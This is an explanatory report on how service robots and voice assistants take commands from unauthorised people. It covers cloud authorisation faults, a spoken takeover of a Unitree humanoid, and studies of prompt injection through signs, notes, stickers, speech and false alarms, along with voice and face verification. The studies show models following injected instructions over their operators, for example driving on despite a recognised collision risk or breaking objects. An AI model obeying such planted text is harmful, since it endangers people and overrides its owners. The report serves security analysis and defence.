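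DJI said it had always encrypted the connection. DroneXL (2026) calls this true but irrelevant, because encryption protects messages on their way to the server, and the server let any logged-in customer read everyone else's messages. DJI says it discovered the fault in late January 2026 and released two updates, on 8 and 10 February. In between, according to DroneXL, a spokesperson told The Verge that the problem was fixed, shortly before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of robots, including the journalist's own, were still reporting in.

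Yarbo had this fault as well as shared passwords. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), removing the shared login would not have been enough, because any customer's genuine login could also reach the whole fleet. In a later update, Yarbo limited customers to robots they own or have permission to use. The Hacker News reported that Unitree added a similar ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026.

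Several standards require authorisation, including IEC 62443-4-2 in CR 2.1 and EN 18031 in ACM-2. In the DJI case, the cameras and floor plans would count as personal information under Part 2 of EN 18031, so the standard covered the fault. It probably did not cover changing a Pudu robot's destination, since that involves no asset. From 2027, the Machinery Regulation's rule on "intended control units" would fit Pudu's failure better, if the robot counts as remote-controlled and someone could get hurt.

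Even where a standard applies, its tests may not reveal the problem. The login in all three products correctly rejects a wrong password, so it would pass that test. Checking each role's permissions doesn't help much either, because two owners have the same role and differ only in which robot they own. The fault was also on the makers' servers, and a laboratory might examine only the robot.

The Romo may offer a real-world check on this. DJI states in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that the robot is already certified to ETSI EN 303 645, EN 18031 and a UL security scheme, but gives no dates. Three certifications failed to prevent a serious authorisation fault if the laboratories finished before February 2026, but they may have tested a corrected system if they finished later. Without the dates, the certificates are not yet evidence for either conclusion.

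### An open microphone

Voice assistants were taking orders from people other than their owners years before robots did. In January 2017, a six-year-old in Texas asked an Amazon Echo speaker for a dollhouse, and a $160 one arrived along with four pounds of cookies. A television presenter in San Diego then repeated the order on air. According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses too. The speakers responded to the word "Alexa", whether it came from the owner, a child or a television.

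The extent of the harm from the broadcast is uncertain. The Register describes attempts to place orders, while Fortune (2017) describes purchases. The story also grew as people retold it. Snopes, a fact-checking site, examined a version with several dozen unwanted orders and quoted a reader who had heard of hundreds.

Three months later Burger King did the same thing on purpose. Kell (2017), in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, describes an advert written to make Google Home speakers talk about the company's Whopper burger. The speakers took their answer from Wikipedia, and pranksters edited the entry to list cyanide among the ingredients. IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* reports that Google stopped the advert from triggering its speakers. Blocking one recording does not make the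 devices check who is giving a command.

A humanoid robot that obeys the wrong person can hit someone, not just waste money as a speaker can. At the GEEKCon security competition in Shanghai in 2025, researchers from the security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid by talking to it. The fullest account, Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), is second-hand. It describes the robot infecting a second, offline robot in under three minutes, and a hacked robot then punching a mannequin to the ground.

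In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk they gave in Hamburg that December, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to gain full control of the Unitree G1's computer. heise online's *39C3* explains that the G1 used a language model to turn speech into actions. The model could also run commands on the operating system with the highest privileges, so anyone close enough to talk to the robot could control far more than its gestures. The researchers add that, combined with a separate fault in Unitree's cloud service, the attack extended to any Unitree robot on the internet.

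The team put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000. Total sales are an upper limit on how many G1s the spoken attack could affect, and the team did not test that many. Unitree told the team that it could fix a different flaw, in the radio remote control, only in its next generation of hardware. It is unconfirmed whether Unitree has blocked the spoken attack.

EN 18031 treats the Echo and the G1 differently. A spoken order for a dollhouse involves no asset under Part 1, although Part 3, on money, might cover it. The G1's microphone gave speakers a route to passwords and system settings, so Part 1 would require authentication. A tester could miss that route, because asking the robot to wave would only make it wave, and EN 18031 doesn't specify which sentences to try. The rule in ETSI EN 304 223 on limiting an AI system's permissions is more promising, because a model that can't run system commands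 won't run them whatever a speaker says. The rule would not stop a visitor from misusing the gestures and tasks that the model still controls.

### How often outsiders take control

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people misuse robots in these ways. Researchers also choose which robots to examine partly for practical reasons. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. Unitree's frequent appearance in these reports is therefore weak evidence that its robots are less secure than expensive rivals that few researchers have examined.

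Makers' records would be more useful, but makers seldom publish incident counts. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data and attributed most of the activity it saw to researchers' tests. CISA had received no reports of public attacks using the Yarbo flaws when it issued its advisory. These statements are only partly reassuring, because owners can't report an intruder they don't notice watching through a camera. CISA's advisory also gives the shared Yarbo login a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but that score doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

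Demonstrations have a different bias, since researchers prepare them in advance and show the attempts that work. A robot punching a mannequin on stage therefore doesn't show how great the risk is in a hotel lobby. Some of the researchers also sell security services. Their findings can still be correct, and Yarbo and DJI both confirmed faults that outsiders had reported.

Reports of injuries are even harder to interpret. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) includes Xu's accounts of an out-of-control robot that injured a colleague's foot and a four-legged robot that ran into children at a Beijing trade show in August 2025. Neither account establishes that anyone gave the robot an unauthorised command. A software fault or operator error could have caused either incident.

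## Experiments with instructions that a robot hears or reads around it

Controlled experiments, most of them on simulated robots, help estimate how often a robot would obey a stranger, which the spoken takeover of a Unitree humanoid at GEEKCon can't show. The experimenters give a robot's AI model a legitimate task, add a sign, a note or a spoken phrase from someone else, and count how often the model follows the added instruction. The rates range from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the model, the wording and how the words reach the robot.

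### Unauthorised commands and jailbreaks

Many studies of robot security deal instead with jailbreaks, in which a user persuades an AI model to break its safety rules. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots that run on language models, treats a robot jailbreak as harmful input from the operator. Suppose the hotel's receptionist tells the delivery robot that it is acting in a film and should drive into a guest. The receptionist has a genuine account and may send the robot anywhere on the guest floors, so checking who gave the order doesn't prevent this. The hotel needs a limit that applies to every user, such as making the robot brake for people whatever its orders.

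Two much-cited studies, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, belong to this group. According to *AuthGuard-R* (2026), BadRobot gave robots' AI models malicious requests for physical actions, and RoboPAIR automated the search for prompts that work. A high success rate in such a study is evidence that a robot will do harm when its user asks cleverly, but not that it takes orders from strangers.

An unauthorised command can be ordinary. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a false voice command to move left when the robot is beside a staircase. One way to tell whether the fault lies in accepting the source of a command or in the action itself is to ask whether the robot should obey the same command from its owner. If it should, as with sending a parcel to Room 110, the fault lies in accepting the source, and authentication can help. Otherwise, the fault lies in the action.

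In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) placed instructions for harmful acts on walls and other surfaces in simulated rooms. They call this an indirect jailbreak because the attacker never addresses the robot. All six models they tested were vulnerable, with success rates of 75 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 59 per cent on GPT-4o. The attacks still succeeded 52 per cent of the time against one existing defence and 65 per cent against another. A robot that ignored instructions written on its surroundings would have been safe from all of these texts, without having to judge which were harmful.

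### Misleading signs in front of a camera

The most thorough test of written commands is *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used software to choose the wording and appearance most likely to produce a wrong decision, then put the resulting readable signs in a robot's field of view. The attacker can't touch the robot or its network, but knows its task and can try out signs on the same AI model beforehand, and is therefore much better prepared than a hotel guest who writes a sign by hand.

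They tested four agents, each with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. The table gives the share of trials in which the model made the attacker's preferred decision, without the sign and then with it. For the first three agents, the software had not used the test images when designing the sign.

| Agent and setting | Correct decision | Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
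|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone making an emergency landing, simulated images | Land on the empty roof | Land on the crowded roof | 0%, then 71% | 22%, then 52% |
| CloudTrack, a drone searching for a police car, simulated images | Reject civilian cars | Accept a civilian car | 0%, then 91% | 15%, then 67% |
| DriveLM, a driving agent, real street photographs | Avoid a collision, for example by braking | Drive on or turn | 2%, then 82% | 33%, then 51% |
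| Small robotic car in a corridor, printed signs | Stop behind another vehicle | Drive on | 4%, then 88% or 93% | 17%, then 54% or 42% |

The small car's two rates are for a sign on the vehicle ahead and a sign beside the route. InternVL often made the wrong decision without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points in the driving test. GPT-4o rarely made the wrong decision without one, so its results are stronger evidence that the signs caused the change.

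The corridor test used photographs from the car's camera, taken in good and poor light. In one recorded answer, GPT-4o identified a risk of collision if the car moved forward, but still chose to proceed because a sign appeared to permit it. In a flight simulator, the drone kept making decisions as it approached. It always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous one in 92 per cent of runs with a sign.

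Burbano and colleagues compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that composes misleading text for one particular image. On images available to both methods, SceneTAP misdirected GPT-4o's landing in 6 per cent of trials and CHAI in 73 per cent. The gap was smaller in the police car search, where the rates were 77 per cent for SceneTAP and 92 per cent for CHAI. The researchers also tested an abstract pattern of the kind that confuses older vision systems. A pattern covering 5.5 per cent of the image raised the rate of wrong landings from zero to 10 per cent, and one covering 64 per cent raised it to 40 per cent. That test used a third model, LLaVA, so its results are only loosely comparable with the others.

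The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance, but appearance still made a large difference in some tasks. Signs in plain colours misdirected GPT-4o's landing in about a quarter of trials, compared with nearly three-quarters when software had chosen the colours too. A guest's improvised notice would probably succeed less often than the headline figures suggest.

The CHAI researchers are sceptical of authentication as a defence. They argue that it needs a closed group of trusted people, such as a household, and fails on public streets, where a car may have to follow a road worker's handwritten sign. When Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) presented *CHAI* at the SaTML security conference, they asked how a robot could determine which signs are legitimate. However, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* lists authentication of written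 instructions among the team's planned research.

Their objection is strong for cars and rescue drones, which have to follow directions from strangers. It is weaker for a hotel robot, because a short list of staff can cover everyone entitled to change a delivery.

### Notes and stickers indoors

A printed note on a table resembles the hotel's notice about Room 110 more closely than a sign designed by software does. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a real robot's workspace with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. Each photograph included one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless greeting. A model received the photograph and an order from the operator, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and replied with a plan, which no robot arm carried out.

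The notes succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never changed the plan, so the effect came from what the notes said rather than the mere presence of text. Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from the operator, the system or a safety procedure worked in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the order.

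Gemini followed the notes more often when its orders were more detailed. It did so in 41 per cent of trials when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, up from 21 per cent with the simplest order. Notes that rewrote the rule had an effect only when the operator had stated one. The hotel's notice is similar, because it replaces the rule that a parcel goes to the room on its label. If the fruit-sorting results also apply to deliveries, a robot with explicit delivery rules could be more likely to follow such notices.

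The model mentioned the note in its explanation in 99.9 per cent of the successful trials. GPT-4o followed 77 per cent of the notes it mentioned and Qwen followed 21 per cent, so the models differed both in whether they noticed a note and in how they treated it.

Three simple defences worked well. Telling the model to ignore written instructions in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7 per cent on GPT-4o and almost to zero on the other two models. Asking the model to check its plan against the original order cut the rate to between zero and 4.1 per cent. Covering all text in the photograph before the model processed it stopped every attack, but a delivery robot with this defence couldn't read room numbers or medicine labels. Samarakoon and colleagues found no loss of ordinary performance, but their scenes contained no notices that the robot should have followed, so the experiment couldn't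 measure the effect of ignoring them.

Text can also mislead a robot without giving it an order. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers with the name of the requested object around simulated homes. The robot mistook something else for that object in 67.8 per cent of 59 episodes, and in some of them it picked up and delivered the wrong item. The wrong label stayed in the robot's map of the room after the sticker was out of view.

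That figure should be read with caution, since Iranmanesh and Liu selected the 59 episodes from 1,199 because they could attribute any failure there to the sticker. They also added an image-recognition model known to be vulnerable to text, as the robot's standard detector was not. It matters more for certification that the owner's command was genuine and the robot tried to carry it out. Checking command sources would not have prevented the error, because the sticker contained a false statement about an object, not a command.

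### Text, speech and sensor data in ROS 2

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) compared attacks using text, speech and false sensor readings on one simulated wheeled robot. The tests used ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used software system that carries messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors. The robot's task was to drive to zone A, and an attack succeeded if the robot drove to zone B or, in the sensor tests, turned or stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there.

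In the text tests, Dorzhiev ran three kinds of injected instruction 100 times on each of five models. Llama 3.3 70B and the far smaller Gemma 3n followed all three kinds every time. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B always resisted a plain demand to disregard earlier instructions, but always followed text formatted like a system message. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three kinds in 99, 93 and 61 per cent of runs. Model size predicted resistance poorly, although five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training.

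The ROS 2 robot's design helps explain these high rates. It took its legitimate order from the text on an object's label, and the attacker's words arrived in the same message, so the robot had no separate order to compare the label with. In the fruit-sorting study, the operator's order reached the model separately from the photograph, and most notes failed. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this separation is why the notes failed.

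The speech tests used computer-generated voices, the transcription program Whisper and only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each attack succeeded in at least 29 of its 30 runs. In one case Whisper garbled nearly every word of the original formatting, but the model still identified the destination and the robot went there in 29 runs. Poor transcription is therefore unreliable protection against an overheard order.

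Attacks using false readings from the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, succeeded in all 90 runs on the same model. The attacker needs access to the robot's internal message network, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with that access could drive the motors directly. Turning on ROS 2's authentication would block the false messages. Nothing comparable protects the microphone, because a passing visitor's voice isn't signed with a secret key the way a program's messages can be.

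Dorzhiev also built a filter that checks for suspicious text before the model receives it. The filter blocked all the known attacks and allowed 20 harmless commands, but 58 of 570 disguised attempts got through. It also blocks any message that names both zones. A similar rule would probably block a receptionist's message that said "take it to Room 110, not Room 101", and none of the 20 harmless commands included such a correction.

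One injected message can affect several robots when they share a model. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested a team of simulated kitchen robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini. They simulated the first robot reading a notice by adding to its observations an instruction to break a mug and an egg. The second robot, which had not received the notice, took part in the breaking in all five runs. When only the second robot received the notice, the first never joined in, probably because the model chose the first robot's action before processing the notice. Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

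In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot carried out the attacker's instruction and also finished its assigned task. A hotel that checked only whether parcels arrived would have missed these cases.

### False alarms and the order to stop

In 2017, researchers used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that people nearby couldn't hear, and others later did the same with a laser aimed at the microphone. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) uses inaudible sound against language models that accept speech. An attacker can target a service robot more simply, by playing an ordinary warning through a loudspeaker.

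Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a home robot that receives a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of what its microphone picked up. The model controlling the robot then chooses one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or calling a person. They inserted short false alarms into the transcript, some telling the robot to stop and others reporting a hazard. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

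The experiments compared seven sets of standing instructions, one of which offered no defence. The table gives results for the five most effective phrases. "Disruption" includes stopping, calling a person unnecessarily and using a turn to acknowledge the alarm.

| Instruction about sounds | Stopped, average of four models | Stopped, lowest to highest | Disrupted, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
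| Treat them as trusted (no defence) | 68% | 45–84% | 45–96% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 58% | 39–94% | 44–100% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 31% | 10–71% | 11–86% |
| Slow down and ask the operator, but don't stop | 24% | 8–45% | 25–100% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22% | 12–34% | 14–100% |
| Ignore all sounds | 12% | 2–30% | 5–98% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 9% | 0–30% | 5–87% |

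The instruction to ignore all sounds reduced the attack, but with it every model responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine warnings, and GPT-5-Nano to 0.6 per cent. Steinberg and Gal report that every prompt that reduced the attack also weakened the response to real hazards, though they give detailed figures only for this one. This happens because true and false warnings produce the same words in the transcript the model receives, so a rule about those words treats them alike.

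The camera helps the model check some false reports. Across all models and prompts, a false report of spilled liquid stopped the robot in only 2 per cent of trials, while a false report of an overheating motor did so in 11 per cent. The model could use the camera to look for a puddle, but it had no reading from the motor. A temperature sensor could settle whether the motor was overheating better than any change to the prompt.

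The disruption figures probably overstate the damage. A robot that uses one turn to acknowledge a remark loses a few seconds, which is less harmful than standing still all evening. Qwen also often acknowledged sounds when nobody was attacking it. When instructed to ignore all sounds, it was disrupted in 98 per cent of attacks, and the false alarm accounted for about 32 of those percentage points.

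The instruction to obey only the operator's voice was the closest defence to authentication in this study, and the weakest of the six. On Qwen, the stop rate rose from 84 to 94 per cent. The model could not follow the instruction because a transcript contains no voice to compare with a registered one. A maker that wants to authenticate speakers has to check the audio before transcription and pass on a result that the rest of the robot enforces.

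Provenance labels alone did not consistently lower the models' stop rates. In one arrangement, the operator's orders and the background speech shared a single audio stream. In another, a label marked each speaker as verified or unknown. Averaged over all 15 phrases and every prompt, the labels cut InternVL's stop rate from 12 to 5 per cent and left GPT-5-Nano's almost unchanged, while Gemini's and Qwen's were slightly higher with labels. The models could read the labels, but no other software enforced them.

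The lowest stop rates, between 2 and 4 per cent, came from a third arrangement in which the operator typed orders and only background speech went through the microphone. However, the paper's discussion describes the false alarm in this arrangement as part of the operator's typed message, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from keeping the two channels separate.

Different warnings stopped the models more often than one warning repeated. Two distinct phrases stopped Qwen in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent for the same phrase twice, and three distinct phrases stopped Gemini in 98 per cent. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat separate warnings as independent evidence, as a safety engineer treats readings from separate sensors. This reasoning is sound when two people have each noticed smoke, but not when both warnings come from the same loudspeaker.

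These findings make it harder to decide whether a robot should obey a passer-by who says "stop". The study counts a stop as a successful attack because the experimenters knew that the alarm was false. The robot doesn't have that information, and a safety engineer would want it to stop in most of the same cases, which is why anyone may use an emergency stop device.

Steinberg and Gal recommend measures outside the prompt, including voice verification, hardware interlocks and a separate safety classifier. Voice verification suits an order to change the destination, but requiring it for "stop" would bring back the same problem. The guest whose sleeve is caught in the compartment door has never registered a voice with the hotel, so the robot would reject the guest's shout along with the loudspeaker's.

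It is better to let anyone stop the robot and let staff restart it quickly, so that a false alarm interrupts its work for only a minute or two. A physical stop button also helps because someone has to be there to press it, whereas a hidden loudspeaker can repeat its warning all night. The robot still needs to respond to shouts, because a person in trouble may not be able to reach the button.

### From the laboratory to robots on sale

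Few of these experiments involved a moving machine. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists CHAI as tested in simulation and physical scenes, but the wall texts of Li and colleagues as tested only in simulation. Simulation can exaggerate the danger. Nagaraja and colleagues passed the text of their notices directly to the model, and they describe their rates as an upper limit because a real camera would misread some words. A robot on sale may also have bumpers and distance sensors that halt it before a collision regardless of its AI model's output, but these would not stop it from taking a parcel to the wrong place.

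The choice of models also limits the conclusions. None of the studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026, and several used small or inexpensive ones. Newer models might recognise an attack more often, or they might read signs more accurately and obey more of them. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable to unfamiliar images partly because it reads text better. Resistance through one channel also does not carry over to another. Qwen3-VL-32B followed only 5 per cent of the notes on the fruit table, but false alarms in its audio transcript stopped it in 84 per cent of undefended trials.

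Most of the studies score a single decision, and longer tasks changed the results in both directions. When Nagaraja and colleagues replaced the two breakages with four dependent steps, the share of steps completed after a false notice fell from 63 to 15 per cent. In Steinberg and Gal's undefended test, however, Qwen's stop rate rose from 28 per cent for single decisions to 87 per cent in four-turn conversations. A robot that accepts a false destination makes only one wrong decision and then navigates there as normal, so the single-decision results are more informative about misdirected parcels than about sabotage that takes several steps.

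The number of trials also affects how reliable a reported rate is. After five runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash appeared to follow one of Dorzhiev's attacks every time, but after 100 runs the rate was 61 per cent. Nagaraja and colleagues used five runs for each attack condition, so their finding that an instruction can spread between robots is more reliable than the exact percentages they report.

The experiments are good evidence that current designs can mistake a stranger's words for an owner's order, and that this happens with models from several companies. They don't measure the failure rate of any robot a hotel could buy. Steinberg and Gal tested the software closest to that of such a robot, with standing instructions similar to those of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, but their robot existed only as text and pictures. A maker's own filters, separate command channels or limits on the model's permissions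 could lower the rates considerably, and a buyer can't tell from these studies whether a particular robot has them.

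## Trials of voice checks, face checks and signed instructions

A hotel has two ways to stop a visitor from redirecting a robot's parcel delivery. The robot can recognise the people who may give orders and refuse everyone else, or it can check each action against an order staff have already approved, no matter who has spoken to it since. Researchers have tested voice and face recognition far more thoroughly than checks against approved orders, but mostly on recordings rather than on robots in busy rooms.

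### How a recognition check makes mistakes

To enrol in a voice check, a member of staff speaks a sentence or two, and the software turns the recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. When someone later gives an order, the software does the same with that speech and compares the two lists. The robot accepts the speaker if the similarity score reaches a threshold. These steps have to happen before transcription, which is why Steinberg and Gal's instruction to obey only a registered voice failed. Face checks work in much the same way with images.

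The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by unauthorised people that the check accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of attempts by authorised people that it refuses. Raising the threshold, the score needed to pass, lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. Suppose the manager's orders score between 0.6 and 0.8, while strangers usually score below 0.5 but occasionally reach 0.65. A threshold of 0.7 rejects every stranger but also many of the manager's orders, while 0.6 accepts all the manager's orders and the occasional stranger. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the two rates are the same. This is convenient for comparing systems, although few hotels would choose that threshold.

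Suppose the hotel robot hears 200 utterances a day from people who are not registered. At a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent, it will mistake about two a day for staff commands. At 1 in 10,000, it will make about one such mistake every 50 days. Most of the utterances will be questions and small talk, so only some of these mistakes could cause the robot to move a parcel.

Those figures assume that the rate applies to the whole check. If the robot compares each voice with 20 registered employees, a stranger has 20 chances to match. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, gives a formula for devices that store several fingerprints, and the same arithmetic works for several employees. If the chance of a false match with one record is p, the chance of at least one false match among B records is 1 − (1 − p)^B. With 20 employees,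 a rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 500, or one false acceptance every two and a half days. A rate of 1 per cent becomes 18 per cent, or about 36 false acceptances a day. The robot can avoid this by asking for a name or reading a staff badge first, so that it compares the voice with only one record.

### Short orders, distance and noise

*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available speaker recognition systems under 11 conditions, including distance, noise and unfamiliar accents. On a standard test of English speech from the media, a recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14 per cent. The best of the 18, which uses the same underlying speech model, averaged 9.96 per cent across the 11 conditions. At that rate, the hotel robot would mistake about 20 of the 200 utterances for staff speech each day and refuse about one staff order in ten.

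Across all 18 systems, the equal error rate averaged at least 15 per cent for distant speech and almost 25 per cent for accents and dialects. The table shows how much utterance length and overlapping voices affected the rate. Each row gives the average for the 18 systems on one collection of recordings.

| What varied | Recordings | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of utterance | VoxCeleb | 4.7% at 3 seconds | 31.2% at half a second |
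| Length of utterance | CN-Celeb | 15.6% at 3 seconds | 36.1% at half a second |
| Overlapping voices | AliMeeting | 4.8%, light overlap | 17.6%, heavy overlap |
| Overlapping voices | CHiME-6 | 14.8%, light overlap | 30.0%, heavy overlap |

Most delivery orders can be spoken within three seconds. A voice check would be least reliable on "stop", the one command that shouldn't need it, because the word takes only about half a second to say.

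Shangguan and colleagues used the systems as released, without score adjustments that a maker might add, so a tuned product could do better. Their recordings also mix difficulties. A test of distance, for example, may also involve a different room and microphone, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from distance alone.

Loud noise harms some voice checks less than one might expect. *A Framework for Robust Speaker Verification in Highly Noisy Environments* (2025) reports equal error rates of 3.3 per cent for one model and 9.7 per cent for another when general background noise was as loud as the speech. Noise-reduction software raised both error rates, perhaps because it also removed some of what distinguishes one voice from another. A maker who adds such software to help a robot understand words could therefore weaken its voice check.

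Real lobbies combine noise with other problems, such as a cheap microphone or a speaker with a cold. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the separate effects add up. In three groups of experiments, the combined error exceeded the sum by an average of only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points for models trained to recognise speakers. Individual settings varied more than that, so a laboratory would still need to test the combinations that matter to it, including whispering in noise. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) reports that noise generally harms the recognition of whispered speech more than that of normal speech. A robot may therefore have more trouble verifying a night porter who whispers orders outside bedroom doors.

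### Several people around one robot

Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot*, tried voice and face recognition on Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Thirty young adults took part in pairs. Each person first read a sentence aloud to register their voice. Each pair then held a group discussion with the robot and, separately, two conversations with it in parallel.

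| Check and setting | Right person | Wrong person | Nobody recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, group discussion | 18.4% | 4.5% | 77.0% |
| Voice, parallel conversations | 26.8% | 0.4% | 72.8% |
| Face, group discussion | 80.0% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Face, parallel conversations | 94.7% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

Abbo and colleagues call face recognition the more reliable method, and it was more reliable for keeping a conversation going. It compares less favourably for deciding whose orders to follow, because in the group discussion the face check named the wrong person more than four times as often as the voice check. A robot can ask again or send the person to reception if it recognises nobody, but it will obey a visitor it mistakes for the manager. The experiment doesn't give a false acceptance rate for strangers, because everyone who spoke was registered.

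*Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) reports 89.7 per cent accuracy for face recognition with up to four people in view. A single accuracy figure like this is of little use to a hotel because it doesn't separate how often the robot accepts strangers from how often it refuses staff.

Even a perfect face check identifies only who is present. If the manager is standing beside a visitor who says "Bring that to the bar instead", the robot also has to work out which of them spoke. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) include this problem in *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, a set of tests from the robot maker AGIBOT. In one example, a shopper asks a robot the way to the cinema while two people beside her discuss going upstairs. The robot must use lip movements to match each sentence to a face, and the direction of each head to separate the request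 from the side conversation. The researchers compared five commercial-style services that process sound and video in real time, using 1,507 recorded or generated sessions across all tasks. None performed consistently well in complex service interactions. The comparison replayed recordings to the services, so it doesn't show how people would react to a robot's mistakes.

### Recorded and cloned voices

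A false acceptance rate normally measures how often a system accepts strangers who speak in their own voices. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested copies of registered voices in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They trained three freely available voice-cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the threshold of a speaker recognition model so that it falsely accepted only 0.01 per cent of ordinary strangers. At that threshold, the model accepted 43.1 per cent of the clones from the weakest program and 82.7 per cent from the strongest.

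The 1 in 10,000 threshold gives the hotel one mistake in about 50 days, but someone with a good recording of the manager might get past it on the first or second attempt. If the manager has appeared in a few promotional videos, those may already contain a good enough recording.

The exact percentages warrant some caution. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues describe their target as commercial, but they tested a model they had trained themselves on mostly English media speech. They also compared sound files, whereas an attacker in a lobby would have to play the clone through a loudspeaker.

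Software that detects fake speech can help, but it performs poorly on unfamiliar kinds of fakes. The best detector in the study had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on clones from the programs used to train it, and 24.84 per cent on a small set that included speech from eight other programs. Makers can prepare for background noise more easily than for new cloning software. Noise raised the rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, but training the detector on noisy speech brought it down to 2.55 per cent.

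Another approach is to detect that a voice is coming from a loudspeaker, which works however the attacker made the recording. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) describes a system that compares the sound reaching a smart speaker's several microphones to tell whether a live person is talking. Its false acceptance rate varied with the playback device, up to 4.14 per cent. That is much better than the detectors did on unfamiliar clones, but a smart speaker stays still, whereas a delivery robot's microphones move past walls and lifts and pick up noise from its motors.

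### How laboratories test recognition systems

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795 covers how to measure ordinary errors, namely false acceptances and false rejections. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool the sensor with a fake, such as a mask or a recording. Laboratories using this standard calculate the share of accepted attacks separately for each type of fake, so poor results against masks aren't averaged with good results against printed photographs.

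The FIDO Alliance uses both standards to certify the recognition components of login devices. Volunteers register and then try to be recognised, which gives the false rejection rate. The laboratory stores their attempts and compares them by computer with other people's records, which gives the false acceptance rate. For the attack tests, it selects 14 types of fake at two levels of difficulty and uses 15 people. The table compares the limits for FIDO's four levels with those in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people who log in to US government systems over a network.

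| Measure | FIDO level 1 | FIDO level 1+ | FIDO level 2 | FIDO level 2+ | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| False rejection | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% | Under 5%, recommended |
| Accepted attacks, per type of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% | Under 7%, recommended |
| People in the error tests | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 | Testing follows ISO/IEC 19795-1 |

The number of volunteers limits how low an error rate a laboratory can measure. With 25 people, it can compare only 300 pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2), too few to detect an error rate of 1 in 10,000. With 245 people, it can compare 29,890 pairs, and a check that errs once in 10,000 comparisons should make about three mistakes. FIDO applies its limit to the upper end of a statistical margin, so a product's measured error rate has to be below the limit to pass.

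The FIDO document applies the 1 in 10,000 limit to levels 1+ and 2+ in its summary table, as above, but to levels 2 and 2+ in a later clause. A hotel buying a robot with a certified face check should therefore ask for the measured rate as well as the level.

These tests would need some adaptation for robots. A phone owner holds the device at arm's length and waits for it to unlock, whereas a receptionist may call to a robot from across the lobby while walking away from it. FIDO requires makers to describe the environment in which a component will operate, so the procedure could in principle cover a lobby, but volunteers would have to speak from realistic distances while other people talk.

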